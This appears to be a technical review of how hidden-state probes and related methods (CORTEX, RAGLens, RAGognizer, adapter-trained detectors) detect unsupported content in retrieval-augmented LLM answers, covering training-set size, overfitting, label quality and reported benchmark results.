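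The signal can also come before the error. At the end of "In 1889, in time for the", the generator's hidden state determines the probabilities for the next token. If these favour events that are not in the passage, a probe could detect this before the error appears. The probe could show only that an error is likely, because the generator still samples the next token at random. An observer model's hidden state reflects what the observer would write next, so it may give a weaker warning of the generator's errors.

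Researchers can also accidentally shift the states by one token. Matys and colleagues point out that the model produces a token before that token is part of its input. They therefore take the token's features from the next step, when the model processes it and predicts its successor. Otherwise, the classifier would receive the features of the preceding token.

Giving a probe two neighbouring tokens might reduce the timing problem. *Two-Token Features and Small-Large Ensembles for VLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tests this on models that process both images and text. Replacing the previous token's state with a second copy of the current one lowered the main score by at most 0.008, compared with a best score of about 0.37 in the paper's layer sweep, so the current state must already have contained most of the useful information in the previous one. A later token could add more, as "in"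 does in the Eiffel Tower example, but waiting for it would delay the warning.

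## How many labelled answers a probe needs

The largest observer that Rathmayr and colleagues tested has hidden states of 5,120 numbers, so a linear probe on them has 5,121 parameters. If the training set has no more than 5,121 answers, such a probe can almost always fit every label perfectly, even if the labels are random. With twice as many answers, it can still fit about half of all possible labellings. A perfect training score at these sizes is therefore no evidence that the probe has found a signal.

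Counting tokens makes a dataset look larger than it is, because tokens from one answer share a source, a topic and much of their context. If $n$ tokens come from answers of $m$ tokens each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between tokens in the same answer, the number of independent examples is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

For 100 answers of 100 tokens each, with a correlation of 0.1 between tokens in the same answer, the 10,000 tokens provide about as much information as 920 independent ones. This is only a rough guide for probes, because the formula strictly applies to estimating an average.

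RAGTruth's 15,090 training answers come from about 2,500 inputs, because six generators answered each input. Six answers based on the same passages are probably less useful for training a probe than six based on different passages, so the number of distinct sources matters as well as the number of answers.

A probe is also limited by the number of training examples with the rarer label. CH-Wang and colleagues trained theirs on about 650 conversational replies, but roughly 70% of these contained errors, which left only about 190 fully supported replies.

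### Training sizes and scores

| Study and data | Training examples | Errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CH-Wang and colleagues, conversations | about 650 | natural | F1 0.94 (random flagging 0.79) |
| O'Neill and colleagues, CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 800 | constructed | F1 0.99 |
| O'Neill and colleagues, ContraTales | 1,600 | constructed | F1 0.75 |
| CH-Wang and colleagues, news summaries | about 3,300 | natural | F1 0.75 (random flagging 0.43) |
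| CH-Wang and colleagues, restaurants | about 3,500 | natural | F1 0.90 (random flagging 0.71) |
| *CORTEX*, RAGTruth question answering | 4,530 | natural | AUROC 0.92–0.94 on tokens |
| Rathmayr and colleagues, all of RAGTruth | 15,090 | natural | AUROC 0.879–0.894 on answers |

The tasks, base rates, detectors and measures differ across these rows, so they don't form a learning curve, which shows how one method's score on one test set changes as the training set grows. F1 falls from 0.99 with 800 news summaries to 0.75 with 1,600 ContraTales stories because the stories are much harder. The table does show that several hundred answers can be enough to beat random flagging on a narrow task.

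Even scores from the same paper are not always comparable. For the 14-billion-parameter observer, Rathmayr and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.803 in cross-validation on 5,000 answers and 0.894 on the test set after training on all 15,090. The two figures come from different evaluation data, and they warn against comparing the cross-validation scores with their other results.

### Learning curves for related detectors

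There may be no published learning curve for a plain hidden-state probe on natural errors in document-based answers. The closest evidence comes from constructed errors, other kinds of detectors, or answers about images.

Lee and colleagues used paired acceptable and unacceptable answers to compare logistic regression on the full hidden state with a classifier that first reduced the state to three directions, chosen for how closely they varied with the labels. The three-direction classifier did better with 200 labels or fewer, while logistic regression on the full state did better from 500 labels. This makes sense because a small training set is not enough to estimate thousands of weights reliably, but with more labels a classifier can learn to use signal outside the three directions.

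In two other papers, detectors trained on 100 labels did nearly as well as those trained on larger sets. In *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning* (2026), a detector that uses spectral summaries instead of raw hidden states had an AUROC of 0.84 with 100 labels from the *HaluEval* benchmark and 0.86 with the full training set. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) studies a model that answers questions about images. Its detector had an AUROC of 0.936 when trained on 50 supported and 50 unsupported tokens, 0.956 with 500 of each, and 0.962 with 1,000 of each. Training and test images were separate, so the detector could not succeed by recognising an image.

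Classifiers that read text may need many more labels than probes, because they also have to learn useful features. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a fine-tuned DeBERTa text classifier had an F1 of 0.01 on *HaluEval* after training on 2,100 examples, 0.70 after 5,300 and 0.95 after 21,000. The score of 0.01 could partly reflect a badly placed threshold.

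*Hallucination as an Anomaly* (2026) comes closer to the missing experiment. It retrains a detector on 50 to 1,000 examples, including some from CoQA, whose questions come with passages. However, the detector is more complex than a linear probe. Each test set also has only 200 answers, so an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.03, which is too large to show where extra labels stop helping.

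Results from very small training sets are weaker on document-based answers. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025) report AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.78 for linear probes trained on 100 answers, across five question-answering and summarization datasets. Their own method uses labels only to choose up to ten attention heads, then averages those heads' scores for how weakly the answer's tokens attend to the prompt. Its AUROC was 0.65 to 0.76 on RAGTruth's question answering, depending on the generator, and its performance did not drop much with only 50 labelled answers.

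A few hundred labelled answers may be enough to show whether a probe works at all on a narrow task. Detecting natural errors in long answers probably takes more. The 15,090 answers in RAGTruth are enough to train a useful probe, but nobody has shown that a probe needs that many. Researchers could find out by training on the answers to 100, 300, 1,000 and all of the roughly 2,500 inputs, retuning the probe at each size and using the same test set throughout.

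### Overfitting and how to reduce it

Without extra precautions, the probe on the 14-billion-parameter observer had an AUROC of 0.9995 on its 15,090 training answers but only 0.801 on the test set. It had overfitted, meaning it had learned accidental features of the training answers that did not help with new ones.

Rathmayr and colleagues reduced overfitting with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the hidden states vary most, without using the labels. Keeping the first 512 directions leaves the probe with 513 parameters to fit. The table gives test AUROC for each observer.

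| Observer | Numbers per state | Full state | 256 directions | 512 directions | 1,024 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,048 | 0.851 | 0.877 | 0.879 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3,584 | 0.810 | 0.884 | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.786 | 0.881 | 0.888 | 0.882 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5,120 | 0.801 | 0.892 | 0.894 | 0.892 |

Projecting the hidden states onto 512 directions reduced the gap between training and test AUROC from 0.087–0.202 to about 0.01. The smallest observer scored highest on full states, probably because its probe had the fewest parameters, but the largest scored highest after projection. Comparisons of observers can therefore be misleading if their probes overfit to different degrees.

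PCA can also discard useful information, because a direction with little variation may still separate supported from unsupported answers. In Lee and colleagues' paired data, the difference between the two groups' means accounted for less than 3% of the total variation. A probe using only the 100 directions with the most variation had an average AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.952 for a probe using the full state and a strong penalty on large weights.

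That penalty, called L2 regularization, is the other remedy. Instead of removing directions, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2 + C\sum_i L_i,$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on answer $i$ and a smaller $C$ makes the penalty stronger. Suppose two answers differ by 2 along a direction that varies widely and by 0.02 along one that barely varies. To separate their logits by 2, the probe needs a weight of 1 on the first direction or 100 on the second. The penalty is 0.5 in the first case and 5,000 in the second, so the probe will use the second direction only if it reduces the loss on many answers.

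Rathmayr and colleagues tried eleven values of $C$ and chose among them using only the training data. Full-state probes then reached a test AUROC of 0.886 to 0.900, 0.006 to 0.010 higher than with 512 PCA directions for each observer. If anything, the comparison favoured PCA, since the researchers had chosen its 512 directions using test scores. They kept PCA anyway because it needs no search for $C$ and they had decided in advance to switch only for a gain above 0.015.

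Lee and colleagues also found the usual penalty too weak. On instruction-tuned models, lowering $C$ from 1 to 0.001 raised average AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957. CH-Wang and colleagues used no penalty and relied on early stopping, ending training once the score on separate validation data had not improved for ten passes.

### Testing a probe with random labels

A control task measures how much a probe can memorize. Researchers replace the real labels with random ones and train the same probe again. Any success on the training answers must then come from memorization, since random labels have no pattern to learn.

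For a rough idea of what to expect, consider a probe fitted by least squares to balanced random labels. With $p$ parameters and $n$ answers, its training AUROC is approximately

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{2p}{n-p}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 15,090 answers, this gives 0.84 for 5,121 parameters but only 0.60 for 513. With 1,000 answers, even the 513-parameter probe would reach 0.93, so 512 directions would be too many for a dataset of that size without a further penalty. Logistic regression would give somewhat different figures.

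In a random-label control, Lee and colleagues report an AUROC within 0.003 of 0.500 on held-out answers. This is a useful check that no information leaked between training and test data. But a probe that memorized every training label would also score 0.5 on new answers with random labels, so measuring memorization also requires the training score.

A better control for RAGTruth would give each input one random label, shared by all six of its answers. A probe could train on five generators' answers and be tested on the sixth's. A score above 0.5 would show that the probe had memorised which label belonged to which source. The ordinary split between training and test inputs prevents such memorisation from inflating scores, but a random split of answers would not.

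### Labels that match the task

More labels don't necessarily help if they measure something other than whether the passages support the answer. Rathmayr and colleagues also trained probes on question-answer pairs without passages, using 428,619 pairs for each Qwen observer and 100,000 for Llama. The labels came from word overlap with a reference answer, so they measured correctness instead of support. On RAGTruth's test set, these probes had AUROCs of 0.642 to 0.723, which were 0.162 to 0.236 lower than those of probes trained on the 15,090 RAGTruth answers.

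The probes trained on question-answer pairs also differed from the RAGTruth probes in using the full hidden state, a separately chosen layer and observers with weights compressed to 4 bits. They still trailed RAGTruth probes that also used the full state by 0.080 to 0.208. This comparison probably understates the value of matching labels, since the full-state RAGTruth probes overfitted badly, while the 428,619 question-answer examples left much less room for that. Some of the remaining gap could come from the layer or the compressed weights. The experiment also can't separate the effect of leaving out the passages from the effect of labelling correctness.

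Obeso and colleagues varied the amount of training data for probes that detect made-up names and dates in answers generated without documents. Probes trained on short trivia answers got better at checking long answers as the training set grew, but at every size their AUROC was about 0.10 lower than that of probes trained on long answers. When tested on short answers, probes trained on long answers were less than 0.05 behind those trained on short ones. Someone who wants to check long answers should therefore label at least some long answers, even though short ones take less work to label.

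When CH-Wang and colleagues trained probes on constructed errors, the probes did worse on natural conversations and restaurant descriptions than probes trained on natural examples. A shortage of examples can't explain this difference either, because the constructed training sets were as large as the natural ones.

### Labels from automatic checks

Automatic labels are one way to avoid paying annotators. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues had Llama 2 7B answer questions from SQuAD 2.0, which pairs each question with a passage that may not contain the answer. Their first labelling method looks for a reference answer in the model's answer, then uses a smaller model to compare the meanings of the two. For unanswerable questions, it looks for phrases such as "not stated". In the second method,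 a Mistral model judges whether the passage supports the answer. The researchers stored both labels but trained their probes on Mistral's.

Simple checks are bad at detecting unsupported additions. If the reference answer is "1889", a check that only looks for the right year accepts "In 1889, in time for the World's Fair". A judge that reads the whole answer can catch the unsupported phrase.

With 10,500 answers for training and model selection, five nonlinear probes had AUROCs of 0.744 to 0.858 on 5,000 separate answers. The probe with the lowest test score had the highest score on the training data, 0.953. The training and test labels were both generated automatically, so these figures measure how well the probes predict the labelling system's output.

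Automatic labels are also sometimes wrong. If a share $\varepsilon$ of them is wrong at random, $n$ labels are as useful as roughly $(1-2\varepsilon)^2 n$ clean ones. When Obeso and colleagues checked 50 spans, the automatic labels agreed with a human's on 84%. If the other 16% were random mistakes, a researcher would need about twice as many automatic labels as clean ones. Adding data doesn't correct systematic mistakes, such as always accepting an answer that contains the right year.

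### Fine-tuning on correct text

O'Neill and colleagues tried to improve the observer without adding examples of errors. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 correct endings from ContraTales, using ordinary next-token prediction, and then retrained the probe on the original labelled data. F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.89 for Gemma 2 9B, by 0.17 for Gemma 2 2B and by 0.10 for the much smaller GPT-2.

The experiment shows better detection with the same labelled examples, but it does not show that the probe could match its original performance with fewer. Collecting correct text can also require checking, because an answer that looks correct may contain unsupported additions. Organisations that already have carefully checked answers could use those.

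The paper doesn't say whether the 1,000 endings came from stories outside the probe's test fold. If some came from test stories, fine-tuning could have made those correct endings familiar to the observer, and the probe could have detected that familiarity instead of the contradiction. Repeating the experiment with separate stories for fine-tuning and testing would settle this.

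## Changes that make the signal easier to read

One way to get more from the same labels is to fine-tune an observer on correct text, as O'Neill and colleagues did. Three later methods change what the classifier receives. CORTEX subtracts the hidden states that the observer computes without the documents, RAGLens breaks each hidden state into a long list of features, and RAGognizer trains the language model and the detector together. Each beat ordinary probes in its developers' tests, although some of the improvement came from simpler changes, such as smoothing the scores or pooling over tokens.

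### Subtracting a run without the documents

An observer's hidden state at "1889" reflects the token itself, the sentence so far, the question and the passage. Only the passage's contribution bears directly on support. *CORTEX*, published by KDDI Research in June 2026, tries to isolate that contribution by running the observer twice, once on the question, documents and answer, and once on the question and answer alone. The answer's tokens are the same in both runs, so the method can subtract one state from the other, token by token:

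$$\Delta\mathbf{h}_i = \mathbf{h}_i^{\text{with}} - \mathbf{h}_i^{\text{without}}.$$

The KDDI researchers expect the documents to change the states of supported tokens coherently, and to change those of unsupported tokens less. The classifier receives the whole vector, so it can use the direction of the change as well as its size. Direction matters when an answer contradicts a document, because a passage that gives 1889 probably changes the state at "1899" a great deal, even though it doesn't support that date.

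Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, tested a simpler version of the same idea, using the observer's probabilities instead of its hidden states. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, the score is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ln p_i^{\text{with}} - \ln p_i^{\text{without}}\right],$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the observer gives to token $i$. If the passage raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, that token contributes $\ln 3 = 1.10$. A sentence with a small gap looks unsupported. But an observer that remembers when workers finished the Eiffel Tower might give "1889" a probability of 0.90 without the passage and 0.99 with it. The date then contributes only 0.10, although the passage supports it.

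Bouke found that the signal was weakest on short-answer questions, where the observer can answer from memory. On 4,191 sentences from RAGTruth, the gap had an AUROC of 0.717 to 0.745 across six observers, and a trained classifier reached 0.773. A prompted language model and a fact-checking model that read the full context were more accurate, and adding the gap did not improve them. The prompted model took about 47 times as much computation as calculating the gap with a 1.5-billion-parameter observer.

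Removing the documents also shortens the input and moves the answer's tokens to earlier positions. Bouke warns that this can change the observer's predictions for reasons unrelated to support. The subtraction in CORTEX has the same weakness, although a trained classifier can learn to ignore changes that occur in every answer.

### Evidence that arrives through the answer

Both runs include the answer, which causes a further problem. Suppose the answer is "In 1889, late in the nineteenth century." The passage supports "nineteenth", but even without the passage, the observer can predict that word from the earlier "1889". The documents may therefore change the state at "nineteenth" very little, which would make the supported word look unsupported.

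*CORTEX* corrects for this by estimating how much the documents changed the earlier answer tokens that the current token attends to:

$$\overline{\Delta\mathbf{h}}_i = \sum_{j<i}\alpha_{ij}\,\Delta\mathbf{h}_j, \qquad \mathbf{c}_i = \Delta\mathbf{h}_i - \overline{\Delta\mathbf{h}}_i.$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$ in the run with documents. A small network with two hidden layers takes $\Delta\mathbf{h}_i$ and $\mathbf{c}_i$ as input.

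For example, suppose each change is a single number. The documents change "nineteenth" by 1 and "1889" by 4, and half of the attention from "nineteenth" goes to "1889". Ignoring the other tokens, the second feature is $1 - 0.5\times4 = -1$. An invented word might also change by 1, but with half of its attention on a word that changed by only 0.4, which gives $1 - 0.5\times0.4 = 0.8$. The two words have the same $\Delta\mathbf{h}$ but different values of $\mathbf{c}$, so the classifier can separate them.

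The correction could also hide errors. In "In 1889, in time for the World's Fair", the unsupported phrase may attend strongly to the supported date, just as "nineteenth" does. In the published example, the correction removes false alarms from a fully supported answer, but the overall scores don't show whether it also makes the detector miss some unsupported additions.

### Smoothing scores into spans

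Annotators mark continuous spans, whereas a token classifier often gives a high score, a low one and another high one within a single phrase. CORTEX therefore adjusts each score using its neighbours. It assumes that each token has a hidden label $z_i$, 1 for unsupported and 0 for supported, and that neighbouring labels agree with probability $p_{\text{stay}}$. Each possible sequence of labels gets the weight

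$$\prod_{i=1}^{T}\phi_i(z_i)\prod_{i=1}^{T-1}\rho(z_i,z_{i+1}),$$

where $\phi_i(1)$ is the classifier's score $s_i$, $\phi_i(0)$ is $1-s_i$, and $\rho$ is $p_{\text{stay}}$ if the two labels agree and $1-p_{\text{stay}}$ if they don't. A token's smoothed score is the share of the total weight that belongs to sequences in which it is unsupported.

Take three tokens with scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, and a 0.9 chance of staying in the same state. If the middle token is unsupported, each neighbour contributes a factor of $0.9\times0.9 + 0.1\times0.1 = 0.82$, counting both of its possible labels. If the middle token is supported, each neighbour contributes $0.9\times0.1 + 0.1\times0.9 = 0.18$. The middle token's smoothed score is

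$$\frac{0.3\times0.82^2}{0.3\times0.82^2 + 0.7\times0.18^2} = \frac{0.202}{0.202+0.023} \approx 0.90.$$

The same rule reduces isolated high scores. With scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, the middle one falls to 0.30. This removes some false alarms but can also erase a real error only one token long. *CORTEX* uses a much higher $p_{\text{stay}}$ of 0.993 for token scores, which lowers the middle score in this example to 0.11. In one published case, the smoothing also joined several separate errors into one long span that included supported words. Because each score depends on later tokens as well as earlier ones, the full method cannot give a final score while the answer is still being written.

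### How much each step adds

The KDDI researchers tested CORTEX on RAGTruth's question-answering data, with three observers. About 5% of the tokens seem to be unsupported, judging by a baseline that ranked tokens no better than chance and had an average precision of 0.048. With Llama 3.1 8B as the observer, CORTEX reached an average precision of 0.569, compared with 0.389 for SAPLMA, which applies an ordinary probe to the run with documents. The two methods' AUROC scores were closer, at 0.928 for CORTEX and 0.888 for SAPLMA.

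The next table shows what each step added with Qwen3-8B as the observer. The answer scores use the highest token score and lighter smoothing.

| Version of CORTEX | Tokens: average precision | Tokens: AUROC | Answers: average precision | Answers: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference only | 0.473 | 0.907 | 0.604 | 0.885 |
| With correction for earlier tokens | 0.534 | 0.916 | 0.691 | 0.901 |
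| With correction and smoothing | 0.594 | 0.937 | 0.760 | 0.908 |

With the same observer, the ordinary probe had a token-level average precision of 0.418. Subtracting the second run, correcting for earlier tokens and smoothing therefore each added about 0.06. Using the final-layer state from the run with documents, without subtraction, would have tested the central idea more directly.

Smoothing can be added to any token classifier. The KDDI researchers also applied it to SAPLMA and to a version of RAGLens that they adapted to score tokens. The table gives average precision on the same RAGTruth data before and after smoothing.

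| Detector | Llama: before | Llama: after | Qwen: before | Qwen: after | Mistral: before | Mistral: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.389 | 0.491 | 0.418 | 0.508 | 0.403 | 0.497 |
| RAGLens | 0.427 | 0.519 | 0.458 | 0.507 | 0.424 | 0.526 |
| CORTEX | 0.518 | 0.569 | 0.534 | 0.594 | 0.486 | 0.547 |

Smoothing the ordinary probe's scores cuts CORTEX's lead with Llama from 0.18 to 0.08. After smoothing, RAGLens has a slightly higher AUROC than CORTEX with Llama and Mistral. On HalluRAG, it also has a higher average precision with Qwen and Mistral. HalluRAG's token labels cover whole sentences, so they particularly favour smooth scores. CORTEX led on RAGTruth with all three observers before and after smoothing, so the comparison still supports using the run without documents, though the advantage is much smaller than in the headline figures.

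The two runs take little compute. Extracting the states, training the classifier and testing it on the RAGTruth questions took about 20 minutes on one A100 GPU. CORTEX's developers describe it as, to their knowledge, the first token-level detector designed specifically for RAG, but RAGognizer, which also scores tokens in RAG answers, appeared two months earlier, in April 2026.

### Sparse features

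A hidden state of 4,096 numbers can represent far more than 4,096 concepts, because each concept can have its own direction and only a few are relevant at any token. As a result, a single number in the state usually reflects several concepts at once. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. In a common design, it computes

$$\mathbf{z} = \text{TopK}(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{d},$$

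where TopK keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ as close as possible to $\mathbf{h}$. The autoencoder that Xiong and colleagues used for Llama 2 7B turns 4,096 numbers into 131,072 features, of which 192 are active at each token. It learns these features without any labels for support. Researchers then infer what a feature represents from the text that activates it.

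RAGLens, the detector that Xiong and colleagues introduced in December 2025, first takes each feature's highest value over the answer's tokens. It then measures how much that value reveals about the answer's label $y$, using mutual information:

$$I(z;y) = \sum_{z,y} p(z,y)\log_2\frac{p(z,y)}{p(z)\,p(y)}.$$

Suppose half of the answers contain unsupported text, and a feature is high in 80% of those answers and in 20% of the others. Knowing whether the feature is high provides 0.28 bits of information about the label, out of a possible 1 bit. A feature that is high equally often in both groups provides none. Xiong and colleagues divide each feature's values into 50 bins, calculate how much information the feature provides about the label, and keep the best 1,000 features. Because they score each feature separately, they can select many that carry the same information and miss some that are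 useful only in combination.

The final classifier is an additive model:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{1000} f_j(z_j).$$

Each $f_j$ is a learned curve rather than a fixed weight as in logistic regression, so a feature can have no effect up to some value and a large effect above it. The model still adds up the features' separate effects, which makes it easy to see how much each one contributed to a decision. But as in a linear probe, the effect of one feature cannot depend on the value of another.

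Some of the selected features indicate what kind of error the answer contains. In Llama 3.1 8B, one feature responds to specific numbers and times that the source doesn't give, such as "at the age of 34". To check this description, the researchers had GPT-5 use it to predict how strongly the feature would respond to 24 new examples. The predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the actual values.

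Editing the source is a stronger test because the answer stays the same. One source said that eligibility for a military medal had been renewed retroactive to January 1, and the summary added the year 2021. A second Llama feature, which responds to ungrounded numbers, was highly active on the added year. It stayed active when the researchers changed the source to say 2023, but its activation fell significantly when they changed the source to say 2021. Its activation also fell when they removed the documents from a question-answering prompt, so the feature doesn't simply respond to numbers that lack a source. These cases show that a feature can respond to the relation between answer and source. They don't show how reliably it does so, because the researchers chose examples where the feature was already highly active.

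RAGLens can also flag text for a model to revise. Xiong and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B to correct 450 of its answers, and two people judged a sample of 45. Unsupported text appeared in 71% of the originals, 62% of the revisions made after a general warning, and 56% of those made after one that listed the suspicious spans. The difference between the two warnings was only three answers in this sample. GPT-4o, which judged all 450 answers, found a smaller overall drop, from 38% to 34%.

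### Do sparse features improve detection?

Xiong and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.841 for RAGLens and 0.711 for SAPLMA on Llama 2 7B's own answers in RAGTruth, and 0.896 and 0.803 on Llama 2 13B's. But RAGLens differs from SAPLMA in its pooling and classifier as well as its features. The following table shows AUROCs for some of these choices separately, with Llama 2 7B's features and separate training for each task.

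| Tokens | Features | Classifier | News summaries | Question answering | Business descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | selected | additive | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.830 |
| Maximum over tokens | all | logistic regression | 0.731 | 0.834 | 0.840 |
| Maximum over tokens | selected | logistic regression | 0.766 | 0.847 | 0.801 |
| Maximum over tokens | selected | additive | 0.819 | 0.884 | 0.845 |

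Pooling over the answer instead of using its last token adds about 0.07 on summaries and questions. Learned curves add 0.04 to 0.05 over logistic regression on all three tasks. Neither gain depends on sparse features, since a probe could also pool ordinary hidden states and apply an additive model to them.

Xiong and colleagues also tried replacing the sparse features with Llama 2 7B's ordinary hidden states, while keeping the feature selection and the additive model. The two versions performed about equally well when many features were selected. With fewer features, the version with ordinary states got worse faster, especially on datasets that contain only one task. Sparse features therefore help mainly by concentrating the signal in a small set that people can inspect.

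Sparsity can lose information. With Llama 3.2 1B, detection was more accurate with feature values from before the step that sets weak features to zero, when each feature is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. Using the values from after that step lowered accuracy from 78.1% to 76.1% on RAGTruth and from 68.7% to 56.4% on TofuEval, a set of meeting summaries.

These results help reconcile RAGLens with the work of Dubanowska and colleagues, who found no consistent benefit from sparse features. On Llama 2 7B's answers to all three RAGTruth tasks, their sparse-feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.711, compared with 0.795 for logistic regression on the last token's ordinary hidden state. The autoencoders probably don't explain the difference from RAGLens, because both teams used published autoencoders for the middle layers of the same model.

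How the two teams pooled the features may matter more. RAGLens takes each feature's maximum activation over the answer only, but Dubanowska and colleagues took it over the prompt and the answer together. If a feature is highly active somewhere in the passage, its maximum can stay the same whatever the answer contains. Dubanowska and colleagues also selected 4,096 features by the difference in average activation between supported and unsupported answers, and tried taking features from the last token alone.

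The token-level tests in *CORTEX* also show no consistent advantage for sparse features over ordinary states. On RAGTruth, sparse features had higher average precision with all three observers before smoothing, but after smoothing the two were level when Qwen was the observer. On HalluRAG, sparse features did worse with all three observers before smoothing.

A simple probe can also match the RAGLens result. The mean-pooled linear probe on Rathmayr and colleagues' largest observer scored 0.842 on Llama 2 7B's answers, so sparse features aren't necessary for a score at this level. However, that observer was twice as large and its probe was trained on answers from all six generators, so the comparison doesn't show that the simpler method is equally good under the same conditions.

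### Training the model and the detector together

Probes normally leave the language model unchanged. RAGognizer, the method of Ridder and colleagues, instead trains the model so that supported and unsupported tokens become easier to separate. It adds a detection head, a small network with three layers, to the model's middle layer. It also adds low-rank adapters, often called LoRA, which modify the model's existing weights. For a weight matrix $\mathbf{W}$, the adapted version is

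$$\mathbf{W}' = \mathbf{W} + \frac{\alpha}{r}\mathbf{B}\mathbf{A},$$

where training changes only the two narrow matrices $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{B}$. With the rank of $r=32$ that Ridder and colleagues chose, adapting a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers requires about 262,000 new parameters instead of changing all 16.8 million.

The training loss combines writing and detection:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t}\ln P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + \lambda\sum_{t}\text{BCE}(\hat p_t, y_t).$$

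The first sum is the usual loss for predicting the next token of the response. The second is the cross-entropy between the head's score $\hat p_t$ and the label $y_t$. With $\lambda = 1$, as in the experiments, an unsupported token that the model predicted with probability 0.5 and the head scored at 0.2 adds $0.69 + 1.61 = 2.30$ to the loss. The first sum changes adapters throughout the model, while the second changes the head and the adapters below it.

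Training Llama 2 7B on the RAGognize dataset made supported and unsupported tokens easier to tell apart by their middle-layer states, raising the AUROC from 78.9% to 89.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct reference answers did not improve separability, and it reduced separability in Llama 3.1 8B.

The adapters can cause the lower layers to compute comparisons that the original model never made, so this improvement doesn't necessarily mean that joint training exposed a signal that was already there. As with a nonlinear probe, the detector is better but provides weaker evidence about what the original hidden states contained.

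Joint training also changed what the models wrote. The table gives percentages on test prompts, half of which included the evidence needed to answer. "Text only" means ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers, which Ridder and colleagues did not try with Qwen3-4B.

| Outcome | Llama 2 7B, original | Llama 2 7B, joint | Llama 2 7B, text only | Qwen3-4B, original | Qwen3-4B, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
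| Unsupported, all prompts | 57.0 | 13.3 | 43.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Unsupported, evidence present | 43.0 | 15.5 | 60.9 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| Unsupported, evidence absent | 70.9 | 11.1 | 26.8 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Refused to answer | 23.0 | 45.2 | 66.6 | 45.2 | 46.8 |

For Llama 2 7B, much of the improvement came from refusing more often when the evidence was missing and less often when it was present. The published refusal rates and accuracies imply that the original model refused 36% of prompts without evidence and 10% of those with it. After joint training, it refused 87% and 4%. The rest of the improvement came from giving far fewer unsupported answers when the evidence was present. Qwen3-4B, a newer model, already refused most prompts without evidence, so it had much less room to improve.

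The comparison with text-only fine-tuning is harder to interpret. By the same calculation, the text-only model refused about 58% of the prompts that contained the evidence and answered only 42%. Yet 60.9% of its responses count as unsupported, so this measure, like HalluRAG's labels, must count many refusals as errors.

The two kinds of training also used different text. Joint training needs responses with marked errors, while the text-only version used correct reference answers. The token-prediction term in the published joint loss even rewards the model for predicting tokens labelled unsupported. A better control would use the same responses with $\lambda = 0$, because some of the drop in unsupported answers could come from imitating good answers and refusals in the training data rather than from the detection loss.

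RAGognizer's detection scores are lower on data from other sources. With Qwen3-4B, its token-level AUROC was 93.3% on RAGognize's test set, 90.3% on RAGTruth's questions, and 77.0% on HDM-Bench, another set of document-based answers. The RAGTruth result is good for a detector that had not trained on that dataset. LettuceDetect, which had trained on it, scored 95.6% there but only 61.0% on RAGognize. RAGognizer has the highest average of the detectors compared on all three datasets, but that average includes the test set that matches its training data.

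The detection head adds only 3.7 million parameters and can score tokens as the model generates them. However, reducing a generator's errors this way requires fine-tuning it, which is impossible without access to its weights. Ridder and colleagues trained only on question answering. They found that the answers remained well formed and relevant, but they did not test whether the models became worse at unrelated tasks.

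### Adapters trained on factual errors

Obeso and colleagues had already combined adapters with a detector in September 2025, and they did measure such side effects. Their probes detect false details rather than unsupported ones. The linear head is near the top of the model, and the adapters modify the layers below it. On long answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe on the unchanged model had an AUROC of 0.854, and adding adapters raised it to 0.894. When 10% of correct details were wrongly flagged, the adapters raised the share of false details caught from 59% to 68%.

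Without any restriction, the adapters damaged the model. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. Obeso and colleagues tried two remedies. One adds the ordinary next-token loss, as RAGognizer does. The other penalises the KL divergence, which measures how far the adapted model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's:

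$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{adapted}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{original}}\right)_t.$$

If the original model gives each of two possible tokens a 50% chance and the adapted one gives them 55% and 45%, the divergence is about 0.005. A shift to 72% and 28% gives about 0.10. The table shows the effects on Llama 3.1 8B. Win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's responses to the original's, so 50% means no change.

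| Detector | AUROC | KL divergence | MMLU | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, model unchanged | 0.854 | 0 | 70.9% | 50.0% |
| Adapters, no restriction | 0.894 | 0.105 | 63.4% | 35.9% |
| Adapters, next-token loss, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.888 | 0.061 | 72.1% | 47.2% |
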